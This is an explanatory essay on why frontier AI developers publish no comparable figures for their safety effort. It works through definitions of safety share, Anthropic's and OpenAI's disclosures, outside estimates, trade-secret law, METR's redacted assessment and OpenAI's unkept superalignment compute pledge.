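# Why AI developers do not report their safety effort to a common standard

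## What safety-effort reporting means and what has been published

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has safety staff who test its models for dangerous abilities, study how the models arrive at their answers, try to train deceptive behavior out of them and look for customers who misuse them. Newcomers to the subject soon ask what share of its resources each company gives to this work, and whether one gives more than another.

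Nobody outside the companies can say with any confidence how much effort AI developers put into safety. Anthropic has published an estimate for a single week of July 2026, and OpenAI has published a figure for the cost of one kind of monitoring. A columnist has counted safety staff, and a blogger has sorted research papers by their titles. These numbers measure different things against different totals, and there is no accepted way to convert one into another.

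The question has mattered more since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Slowing down can mean moving computers from one use to another, and economists have begun to model the choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computers among research to make models stronger, research to make them safer, and paying customers. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a milder starting assumption. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions and should not be read as forecasts. They also depend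 on how the developer splits its computers, which outsiders mostly have to guess for real companies.

### Safety effort, safety share and a common standard

Safety effort means the staff time, money and computing power that a developer gives to making its AI systems safe. A company needs computing power, or compute, to train, study and run its models. Engineers often count compute in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. Capabilities research, in contrast to safety research, is work meant to make models more powerful.

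A company's safety effort could look large by headcount and small by compute, or the reverse. Fifty people who write policies and interview experts may use almost no compute, while three people running one large experiment may use thousands of chips. Spending could in principle combine staff and compute in one figure, but someone would have to decide what an hour on the company's own hardware costs and how to value the shares that make up part of a researcher's pay.

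A safety share is safety effort as a fraction of a stated total, such as all research compute. The worked example below shows why the total needs to be stated.

A common standard would be one set of definitions, totals, periods and checks that makes figures from different companies comparable. The definitions specify which activities count as safety, and the totals are what safety effort is divided by. A fixed period prevents one company from reporting its best week while another reports its whole year, and a check means that someone outside the company has examined the records. The comparison fails if any one of these is missing. For example, two companies could use the same definitions and total but still mislead readers if one chose a week when a big training run was idle.

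Reporting also differs by who receives it. A company can publish a figure, or give it in confidence to a public authority or an auditor, who checks it and may publish a conclusion without the figure. Competitors can also give their figures to an aggregator, an independent party that releases only a combined result, such as an average or a range.

Developers already report confidentially on related subjects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal Anthropic evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asks how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. OpenAI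 has a comparable arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), these groups examine its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (how far they act as their makers and users intend). Neither arrangement covers the safety share, but both show that a developer will let selected outsiders see what it keeps from the public.

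Shared definitions matter most when an aggregator combines firms' figures without disclosing them individually. If one firm reports safety work as a share of all its compute and another reports it as a share of research compute, the average describes neither firm, and readers can't catch the mistake because they never see the separate figures. By contrast, an auditor inside a company can ask what a category contains, and the public can at least read the notes under a published figure.

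### One company, several safety shares

Suppose a hypothetical company spends 70% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research, 20% on serving customers, and 5% on classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen users' requests and the responses and flag attempted misuse. Even if all of this is public and undisputed, the company's safety share still depends on who calculates it.

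| Safety effort includes | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (5) | All compute (100) | 5% |
| Safety research (5) | Capabilities and safety research (75) | 6.7% |
| Safety research and classifiers (10) | All compute (100) | 10% |
| Safety research and classifiers (10) | Capabilities research, safety research and classifiers (80) | 12.5% |

The highest figure is two and a half times the lowest, and a company could defend either in good faith. Classifiers keep dangerous help away from people who ask for it, which is a fair reason to include them. But running them is also part of serving customers. If traffic doubles, the classifiers' compute roughly doubles too, even though the company has learned nothing new about how to make a model safe.

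The choice of total also affects how the share changes over time. Suppose demand surges and the company shifts half of its capabilities compute to customers, so that capabilities research takes 35%, customers take 55%, and the shares for safety research and classifiers do not change. Safety research is still 5% of all compute, but it has risen from 6.7% to 12.5% of research compute, even though the safety researchers have no more compute than before. The higher figure describes a real change in the balance between the two kinds of research, but a headline about a company "nearly doubling" its safety share would lead most people to think that safety research had grown.

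Real accounts would contain more categories than this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for developers to publish audited breakdowns of their compute and gives an illustrative one: 64% for capabilities research and development, 4% for research and development with minimal effect on capabilities, 4% for safeguard classifiers, 19% for customers, 2% for customer traffic that the company then trains on, and 7% idle. One company may leave idle chips, such as spare machines and new racks that nobody has switched on, out of its total because they do no research and serve no customers, while another includes them. In this breakdown the choice barely matters, since leaving them out changes a 4% share to 4.3%. It would matter a good deal for a company in the middle of a large expansion, with a lot of new hardware waiting for power.

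Chips also differ in computing power. Dean and Larsen propose converting all chip-hours into one unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publishing the conversion ratios. Otherwise, a company could give its safety team older chips and count them as equal to newer ones. If safety researchers had 10% of the chip-hours, on chips a third as powerful as the rest of the company's, they would have about 3.6% of the computing power.

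Mixed-purpose research makes the count harder still. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. OpenAI, in a post about funding independent alignment research, describes the alignment and safety work that responsible development requires as "tightly integrated", and integrated work is hard to report separately. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even where it also helps safety, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work, and they think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. All four want to limit capabilities research, so the strict rule suits their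 purpose. A company that wanted credit for its safety work would prefer to count mixed work as safety. If 10 of the invented company's 70 points of capabilities research also improve safety, and 2 of its 5 points of safety research also improve capabilities, its safety share of research compute is 4% under the strict rule and 20% if everything that helps safety counts as safety.

### Figures from the companies

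Among frontier developers, Anthropic has come closest to publishing a safety share. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees what its AI agents do, and how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic put AI-driven research and development at about 12% for the same days.

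Those two percentages probably should not be presented as separate shares of one total. The 6% is based on what the work was for and the 12% on who or what was doing it, so an AI agent running a safety experiment could plausibly count toward both.

Anthropic gave two reasons for measuring compute. The first is that compute is the main resource in AI development, so its allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort and how that changes. The second is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley quotes the company. This second reason is a good one, because an outsider can check chip-hours against logs, power bills and hardware purchases, whereas nobody can easily check what share of a researcher's week went to safety. Wheatley also reports that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, which makes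 the release something of a proposal for a standard as well as a disclosure.

The figure is a share of research and development compute, so it is closer in kind to the 6.7% in the worked example than to the 5%. To convert it to a share of Anthropic's total compute, a reader needs to know how much of that total goes to research. Safety would be 4.5% of the total if research took 75%, and 2.4% if research took 40%. To publish a comparable number, a competitor would also have to count misuse classifiers and dual-purpose research the way Anthropic does, because those choices changed the invented company's share by far more than real competitors would be expected to differ.

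A single week is a short period for this kind of measurement. Large training runs start and stop, and one that doubled research compute for a few days would halve the safety share over those days, even if safety work did not change. Anthropic calls the numbers a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. EconoTimes adds that the company discussed reserving compute for safety work and capping the part available to AI research agents, but set no ceiling on its total computing capacity in the analysis. The 6% figure does not commit Anthropic to a safety share for next year.

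The 6% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic said in the same release that it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor measures like these. That would provide the check that a common standard needs, though only for one company. Anthropic published the 6% before any such check, but there is no particular reason to think it is inflated. A company trying to impress people would probably have reported a higher figure, and the worked example suggests that this would have been fairly easy to do.

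OpenAI's nearest figure is for monitoring overhead. In August 2026 the company paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. (This 20% is unrelated to the fifth of its compute that OpenAI once pledged to a safety team, a pledge that Fortune (2024) reported it never fulfilled.) The figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because it is the ratio of monitoring to the work being monitored. Converting it to a safety share requires knowing how much of the company's work is monitored. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran, a 20% overhead would put monitoring at about 17% of total compute. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would take about 2%. Neither result would include the rest of OpenAI's safety research.

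The two numbers also differ in kind. Monitoring is a precaution that a company takes while doing other work, and its cost rises with the amount of that work. A developer that doubled its capabilities research and monitored all of it would double its spending on monitoring. Anyone who counts monitoring as safety effort would then record a large increase, caused entirely by growth in the activity that the monitoring guards against. Monitoring can still be included, but this suggests reporting it on a separate line.

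More than five weeks after Anthropic's release, EconoTimes reported the 6% without a figure from any rival. Developers have been quicker to match each other's disclosures on a different measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. The following month, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan remarked that developers rarely share this kind of data, and no law required either company to do so. Loss is easier to report to a common standard than safety effort because it is calculated from a formula, so companies don't first have to agree on a definition, though they may still measure it on different text.

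### Estimates from outside

Evidence on Google DeepMind and xAI comes largely from outsiders working with public information, which they can use to estimate a developer's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research organisation estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) use for research and development and for inference (running finished models). Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses rather than what it owns, because some developers mostly rent from cloud companies. A common standard would also have to choose between these measures. Estimates like these could serve as the denominator in calculating the share of compute used for safety. The numerator depends on how a developer uses its compute internally, which can't be determined from chip counts alone.

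Publications are the most obvious substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) uses the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications had changed.

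Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly reflects its output in 2023.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one title changes its share for an average year by about 17 percentage points. In a later version of the post, Finke noted that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Rounding also loses information, because a title with a 51% chance of concerning safety counts as a full safety publication, while one with a 49% chance counts as not safety. This is a crude way to treat research that serves both purposes. The units also differ, since a front-page announcement on a company blog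 and an entry in an index of papers may represent very different amounts of work. Finke considers this the worst weakness in the analysis.

Readers of the version Finke posted to a discussion forum pointed out more problems with the count. The program had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, so the count was too low for Anthropic in particular. DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its work on language models. The most serious objection was that frontier companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, whereas Finke had expected successful results to appear after a delay of perhaps six months.

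If the reader is right, the method can badly overstate or understate a company's safety effort. For example, a company with 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects might publish all of the former and 10 of the latter. Safety would then make up half of its publications but a tenth of its projects. If the company became more relaxed about publishing and released 30 capabilities papers instead, safety's share of its publications would fall from 50% to 25%, even though its projects had not changed. Finke acknowledges that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the teams that build products may simply have become more vocal. The study does measure reasonably well what each company chooses to show on the pages searched, and its code is open to inspection. Finke calls the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades the companies, a much better version of the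 exercise, but its grades don't measure the share of resources spent on safety either.

Headcount is a closer measure of effort, since companies pay salaries whether or not the work is published. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026), a column, gives what it calls a rough estimate of how the companies divide their staff. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%.

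Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety role" is undefined. A count that also included people who attack their company's own models to find weaknesses, remove abusive users or write policy might be several times larger than a count of alignment researchers alone. The pooled percentage also hides differences between companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those reports count people the way Olson does, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them, but the published total doesn't show how many work at each.

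The total of 11,000 employees includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so 3.4% is a share of the whole payroll and a poor measure of the balance within research. That payroll has also been changing fast. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a rapid increase in openings for go-to-market roles, the people who sell a product and help customers adopt it. If a company with 50 safety researchers among 1,000 staff hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 2.5% even though it still employs all 50 researchers. Job postings could become a source on safety staffing, since hiring pages are public even where strategies are not. However, they show only whom a company hopes to hire, not who already works there or what those people do.

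Olson's column still supports the claim that full-time safety specialists are a small minority at these four companies taken together, because only a much broader definition would raise the estimate from 3.4% of staff to a third. It doesn't support a ranking of the companies. Readers also can't check the estimate against Anthropic's 6%, because Olson's figure is a share of staff at four companies, while Anthropic's is a share of research compute, measured in chip-hours, at one.

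All of these figures measure inputs to safety work rather than its results. One reader of Finke's post dismissed the exercise, arguing that no company's safety work could prevent the disasters it is meant to prevent, so the amount hardly matters. Most people who ask for the figures would not go that far, but the objection is partly right, because a company could double its safety share and waste the increase. A comparable figure would still let outsiders check whether a company's spending matches its statements, which they can't do at present.

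Four barriers might explain why no common standard has appeared. The first is commercial confidentiality, since publishing a safety figure alongside the total could show rivals how much compute a company has and what it is prioritizing. The second is fear of criticism, because the first company to publish a low number draws criticism that silent competitors avoid. Third, competition law may make companies cautious, as rivals who share information about their resources, or agree on how to report them, can appear to be colluding. Fourth, there may be no law requiring developers to produce the figures, which leaves each company free to decide what to count, when to count it and whether to publish the result.

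## Commercial confidentiality: what a safety figure would reveal to rivals

A developer asked for its safety share can reply that the figure is confidential. That may mean the law protects the figure as a trade secret, or only that the company would rather not publish it. Many of the figures people ask for probably belong in the second group, although this depends a good deal on how detailed and recent they are.

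### What counts as a trade secret

The main US federal law on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers almost any kind of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include independent calculation and reverse engineering, so a rival may lawfully work out a figure from public records.

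A frontier developer can easily meet the secrecy condition for most of its internal records, since it restricts access to them and has staff sign confidentiality agreements, but economic value is harder to show.

A total safety headcount would probably not qualify as a trade secret. Researchers put their names on papers and list their jobs on networking sites, and rough counts such as Olson's have already been published. A rival would also probably gain little from learning that a competitor has 200 safety staff rather than 150. A headcount for each team is more likely to qualify, because the Act expressly includes compilations, and US courts have protected them even when the separate entries were public.

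How useful a budget is to a competitor depends heavily on the period it covers. A company's spending plan for next year, broken down by project, is close to a textbook trade secret, because a competitor could respond before the company carries it out. The total the company spent on safety last year is much less useful.

Outsiders can't readily find out what share of its compute a company uses for safety, because the figure is kept in internal logs. But to claim the figure as a secret, the company would still have to explain what a rival could gain from knowing that safety took 6% of research compute and not 4%. It could easily explain what a rival would gain from a list of experiments and the chips assigned to each. Courts decide these questions case by case, and a judge might accept a percentage alone as a secret if the company could describe a realistic way of exploiting it.

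A company may publish its own trade secrets, though doing so permanently ends their protection. The Act gives the company a claim against people who take, use or disclose the secrets without permission. A contract can be stricter; for example, a cloud provider may require a developer to keep prices and chip counts confidential. Whether information is a trade secret matters more when a government compels disclosure, because the company can then raise constitutional objections that it could not raise for information it merely prefers to keep private.

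### The commercial argument for withholding a figure

Since the law leaves the choice to the company, the case for secrecy has to be commercial. It depends on three premises: that the figure reveals the company's research strategy or total resources, that rivals could act on what they learn, and that the resulting loss outweighs the benefit of publishing. The argument fails if any of these is false, and whether it holds varies with the kind of figure.

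| Figure | Reveals strategy or resources? | Could rivals act on it? | Does the loss outweigh the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips used for safety | Yes, for anyone who also knows the safety share | Yes | Often |
| Safety share of research compute | Very little, unless the company reports it often | Barely | Probably not |
| Staff list by team | Yes | Yes, by recruiting | Probably |
| Safety share, published a year late | Almost nothing | Hardly at all | No, though the benefit is smaller too |

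Suppose a developer announces that it used 45,000 chips for safety research and that this was 6% of its research compute. Anyone can divide the first number by the second and find that the developer has 750,000 chips for research. They could not work this out from either number alone.

Rivals do use totals like that. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what OpenAI claimed for itself. A company raising money can evidently use a competitor's smaller capacity as a selling point, which gives the competitor a reason to hide it. A rival could also time a price cut for when the other company is short of chips.

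The memo also shows that rivals already have estimates of each other's totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI as the only frontier lab to have directly disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A company with the largest fleet has less to fear from such a disclosure than one in third place, so OpenAI's example does not prove that disclosure is harmless to every company.

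From a percentage alone, a rival can learn how a company divides one resource between two kinds of work, but not which experiments it ran or which of them succeeded. A rival could still cut its own safety work if it learned that the company does less than it had assumed. That would harm the public, but the company that published the figure would lose nothing commercially.

Frequent reports, such as the fortnightly disclosures Dean and Larsen suggest, would reveal more to rivals. A training run that doubled research compute would halve the safety share while it lasted, so competitors who saw the share fall from 6% to 3% would know that something big had started. If the run lasted two weeks, it would lower the yearly average only to 5.8%. Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of projects outside capabilities research, perhaps 30 of them. The descriptions would help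 outsiders catch mislabelled work but would reveal far more about a company's research than the percentages do. An auditor could read them on the public's behalf.

A company can also reveal more than it intended by reporting the same safety effort as a share of two different totals. The hypothetical company in the previous section gave 5% of all its compute to safety research, which was 6.7% of its research compute. A rival could divide the first percentage by the second and learn that research took 75% of the company's compute. Competitors would be much more interested in this split between research and serving customers than in the safety share, so a common standard would need to use one total or have companies report the split openly.

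Publishing a safety figure late removes most of its remaining value to rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, so a chip count published a year late would have described a company with about a quarter of the computing power. Safety's share of the total goes out of date more slowly, because a company may keep the same priorities as it adds chips, but competitors would still have had a year to study the models those priorities produced. The drawback is that the public also gets the figure late. A year's delay is acceptable for checking whether a developer kept a promise about safety spending, but too long for anyone who suspects that it is cutting safety work to win a race.

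A company that publishes its safety share bears the commercial loss, while most of the benefit goes to others, such as regulators, customers and researchers. If it looks only at its own interests, it will therefore publish less than the public would want, even if it is honest about the loss. People who worry about the pace of AI have their own reasons to want some technical information kept secret, since it could help every developer build stronger models sooner. That concern does not apply to a safety share, which does not teach anyone how to train a model.

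### From a percentage to a number of chips

A developer might object that a percentage is not really separate from an absolute number, because outsiders can estimate the total and multiply. This is true, and the arithmetic is short:

safety compute = total compute × fraction used for research × safety share of research compute

Epoch AI estimates the total from power capacity, reported spending and its own study of large data centers. It converts everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. The table below gives its estimates for December 2025, and the last column shows one percent of each fleet.

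| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | One percent of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17,430 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 15,830 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 11,900 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 9,960 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6,150 |

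Converting the 6% that Anthropic reported for a week in July into an amount of compute requires knowing the fraction of its fleet that goes to research, which is not public. Most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI, so a reasonable guess is between a half and three-quarters. With the median total, that gives 36,000 to 54,000 H100-equivalents for safety. The full 90% range for the total widens this to between 25,000 and 77,000. The true number for July was probably higher, because the total dates from December and Anthropic was adding capacity in between.

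The same method gives an estimate of spending on safety. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If safety had taken 6% of research compute that year too, its safety compute would have cost about $200 million to $300 million, excluding salaries.

So a published share gives competitors a rough absolute figure for safety, but very little else. After the release, a competitor estimating Anthropic's capabilities research could subtract 6% from the company's research compute. That correction is small next to the existing uncertainty, since Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total runs from 29% below the median to 44% above it. Better estimates of the total would shrink that uncertainty, but they would come from power contracts and satellite pictures rather than the safety share.

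The exact size of a developer's chip fleet may well still be a trade secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have and that its models involve some guesswork. Such uncertain estimates hardly make the real number "readily ascertainable", so a company could reasonably keep it secret while publishing the share used for safety.

### Team lists and recruiting

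A rival's recruiters could use a list of safety staff by team to see where a company's expertise is concentrated and which small teams would have to stop work if they lost two people. The list would also show changes in direction. If a team that studies the internal workings of models grew from five people to thirty in a year, competitors could infer that its early results had been promising.

Companies have few legal means of preventing such hires. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A court also cannot use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. A developer that can't keep its researchers by contract has a stronger reason to avoid publishing figures that show where in the company they work.

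But this worry is weaker than it first appears, because recruiters in a small field already know many of the people in it from papers, conferences and former colleagues. A safety researcher who moves to a competitor may well do safety research there too, so the move hurts the employer but does not necessarily harm safety.

The worry about poaching applies to disclosing names and small teams, and a company can report the safety share of its headcount without disclosing either. It could give its full-time safety staff as one number, rounded to the nearest ten or twenty-five, next to its total research staff. Rounding would do little for a company with two or three safety staff, the number given in one report about xAI, but such a company could reveal less by reporting "fewer than ten". It would probably worry more about embarrassment than about poaching.

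### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides the best evidence of what a developer will share in practice and what it will keep confidential. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included headcount and training compute. METR's own description of its access, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model learns from graded attempts at tasks), benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

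Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same compute through better methods, and a competitor would like to know how much progress Anthropic had made and where.

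METR was still able to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also published the benchmark evidence, a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, and said that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It even included a calculation from a private Anthropic report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

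Anthropic let METR say how fast the company was moving but withheld much of the explanation of how, along with what it expected to happen next. A safety share resembles what METR was allowed to say, since it shows how much and not how. However, the assessment does not directly test whether Anthropic would treat it the same way. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, midway through the project and before METR had reached any conclusion. The paper gives no reason. Confidentiality is one possibility, but the check may also have taken too long or run into the problems of definition that make the split so hard to measure. Anthropic published its 6% in September, so it can hardly have regarded every version of the number as a secret. Dropping the check meant that METR lost a chance to confirm the 6%.

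METR did not endorse the redactions either. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for them and added that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, calling the omitted information "highly commercially sensitive", but accepted that its absence made METR's work hard to verify (White 2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress would very likely pass the trade-secret test, but "commercially sensitive" describes a business interest and does not imply that every omitted item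 would.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and pointing out that a case against publication is not a case against confidential disclosure to a committee. He seems to be right. If the harm comes from rivals reading the material, a recipient who keeps it from them does no harm, and the company can object only to the risk of a leak. That risk grows with the number of readers and the value of the material, and it would be slight for a safety share.

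### The exchange of pretraining-loss curves

Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower loss means better prediction. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next, averaged over the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after reading the first three words, the loss on that word is 0.69. At 90%, it is 0.11.

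Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern.

Competitors could learn quite a lot from OpenAI's loss figures. The data covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The chart also included a model that OpenAI had not released. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to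 late 2025 had come from the later stages of training. A rival deciding where to assign its researchers would find this far more useful than a safety share. However, the sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement.

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, the day White refused Byrne's request. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that it runs from the first Claude model to the latest internal systems. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

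Both companies also left out the exact compute that went into each model. Raschka wanted OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would have shown how efficiently the company turns compute into better predictions. Anthropic did disclose that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which Faisal describes as far less than outside estimates had assumed. An upper bound can evidently correct a public misunderstanding without giving the exact number, and rivals probably learned more about Anthropic's efficiency from this one than they would from a safety share.

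Anthropic may have withheld its loss figures only a month earlier. Nathan Calvin, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained them, though he said he had no inside information. His guess is plausible because METR did see pretraining measurements. If it is correct, the most obvious change between November and December was that OpenAI had published first, and Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind. A company's view of what is too sensitive to publish may therefore depend partly on what its competitors have published.

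The exchange is less encouraging as a model for safety figures. Investors welcome a falling loss curve but would not welcome a safety share of 3%. The curves were also easier to release because nobody can compare their heights between companies. A common standard for safety effort would remove that protection, since its purpose is to make companies comparable.

### What developers could publish without helping rivals

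Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold exact chip counts by type and site, budgets for work that has not yet started, the compute assigned to individual projects, and lists of small teams. The case is strongest for details of how a company trains its models more efficiently, because keeping those secret may benefit the public as well as the company. A developer could share some of this information with an auditor and still reasonably refuse to publish it.

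An annual safety share of research compute, rounded to the nearest percent, needs no such protection. A company that still found this too exact could report a range. "Between 5% and 10%" would distinguish a developer at 6% from one at 2% or 20%, though not from one at 9%, and a wider range would show less about changes from year to year. For spending, too, a ratio is safer than a dollar amount. Safety spending as a share of research spending, published after the year's accounts have closed, would not reveal the research budget, but adding the dollar amount of safety spending would let readers calculate it.

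Developers could also report growth, by setting the safety compute of some base year at 100 and publishing later years relative to it. This would hide the absolute amount, much as private units do for loss, but it would not allow comparisons between companies. Publishing the index alongside safety's share of research compute would also reveal how fast total research compute was growing. If a company's safety share fell from 6% to 5% while its index rose from 100 to 200, a competitor could calculate that its research compute had grown to 2.4 times its earlier level. A standard would have to specify which figures companies publish together, as well as how they calculate each one.

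The safest of these options is a rounded annual share, published some months after the year ends. This would reveal less to competitors than Anthropic did in September, when it gave the share for a single week only two months earlier.

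## Fear of criticism and the cost of reporting first

Developers that keep even a rounded annual safety share private may fear criticism more than they fear informing competitors. No developer appears to have given this reason, and a company would be unlikely to announce it, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of an economic theory of when firms disclose and the treatment of companies that did disclose something.

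### What people compare a lone figure with

If four developers published safety shares of 12%, 8%, 6% and 2%, most readers would think the company at 6% was about average. If that company publishes alone, readers have no peers to compare it with, so they judge it by what they think a responsible company ought to do. They mostly use two numbers as benchmarks for this.

The older one is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

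The promise was for much less than a fifth of OpenAI's future computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. If it had secured about that much by July, a fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. "Secured" may have included chips on order, which would raise the percentage. Even so, OpenAI could quite possibly have kept its promise and still reported a single-digit share for the team by 2025.

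OpenAI did not keep its word, according to a 2024 investigation by Fortune. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that the team never got the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. It was apparently never clear whether OpenAI meant to supply the compute evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. Other companies could conclude that promising a specific amount exposes them to criticism if they fall short.

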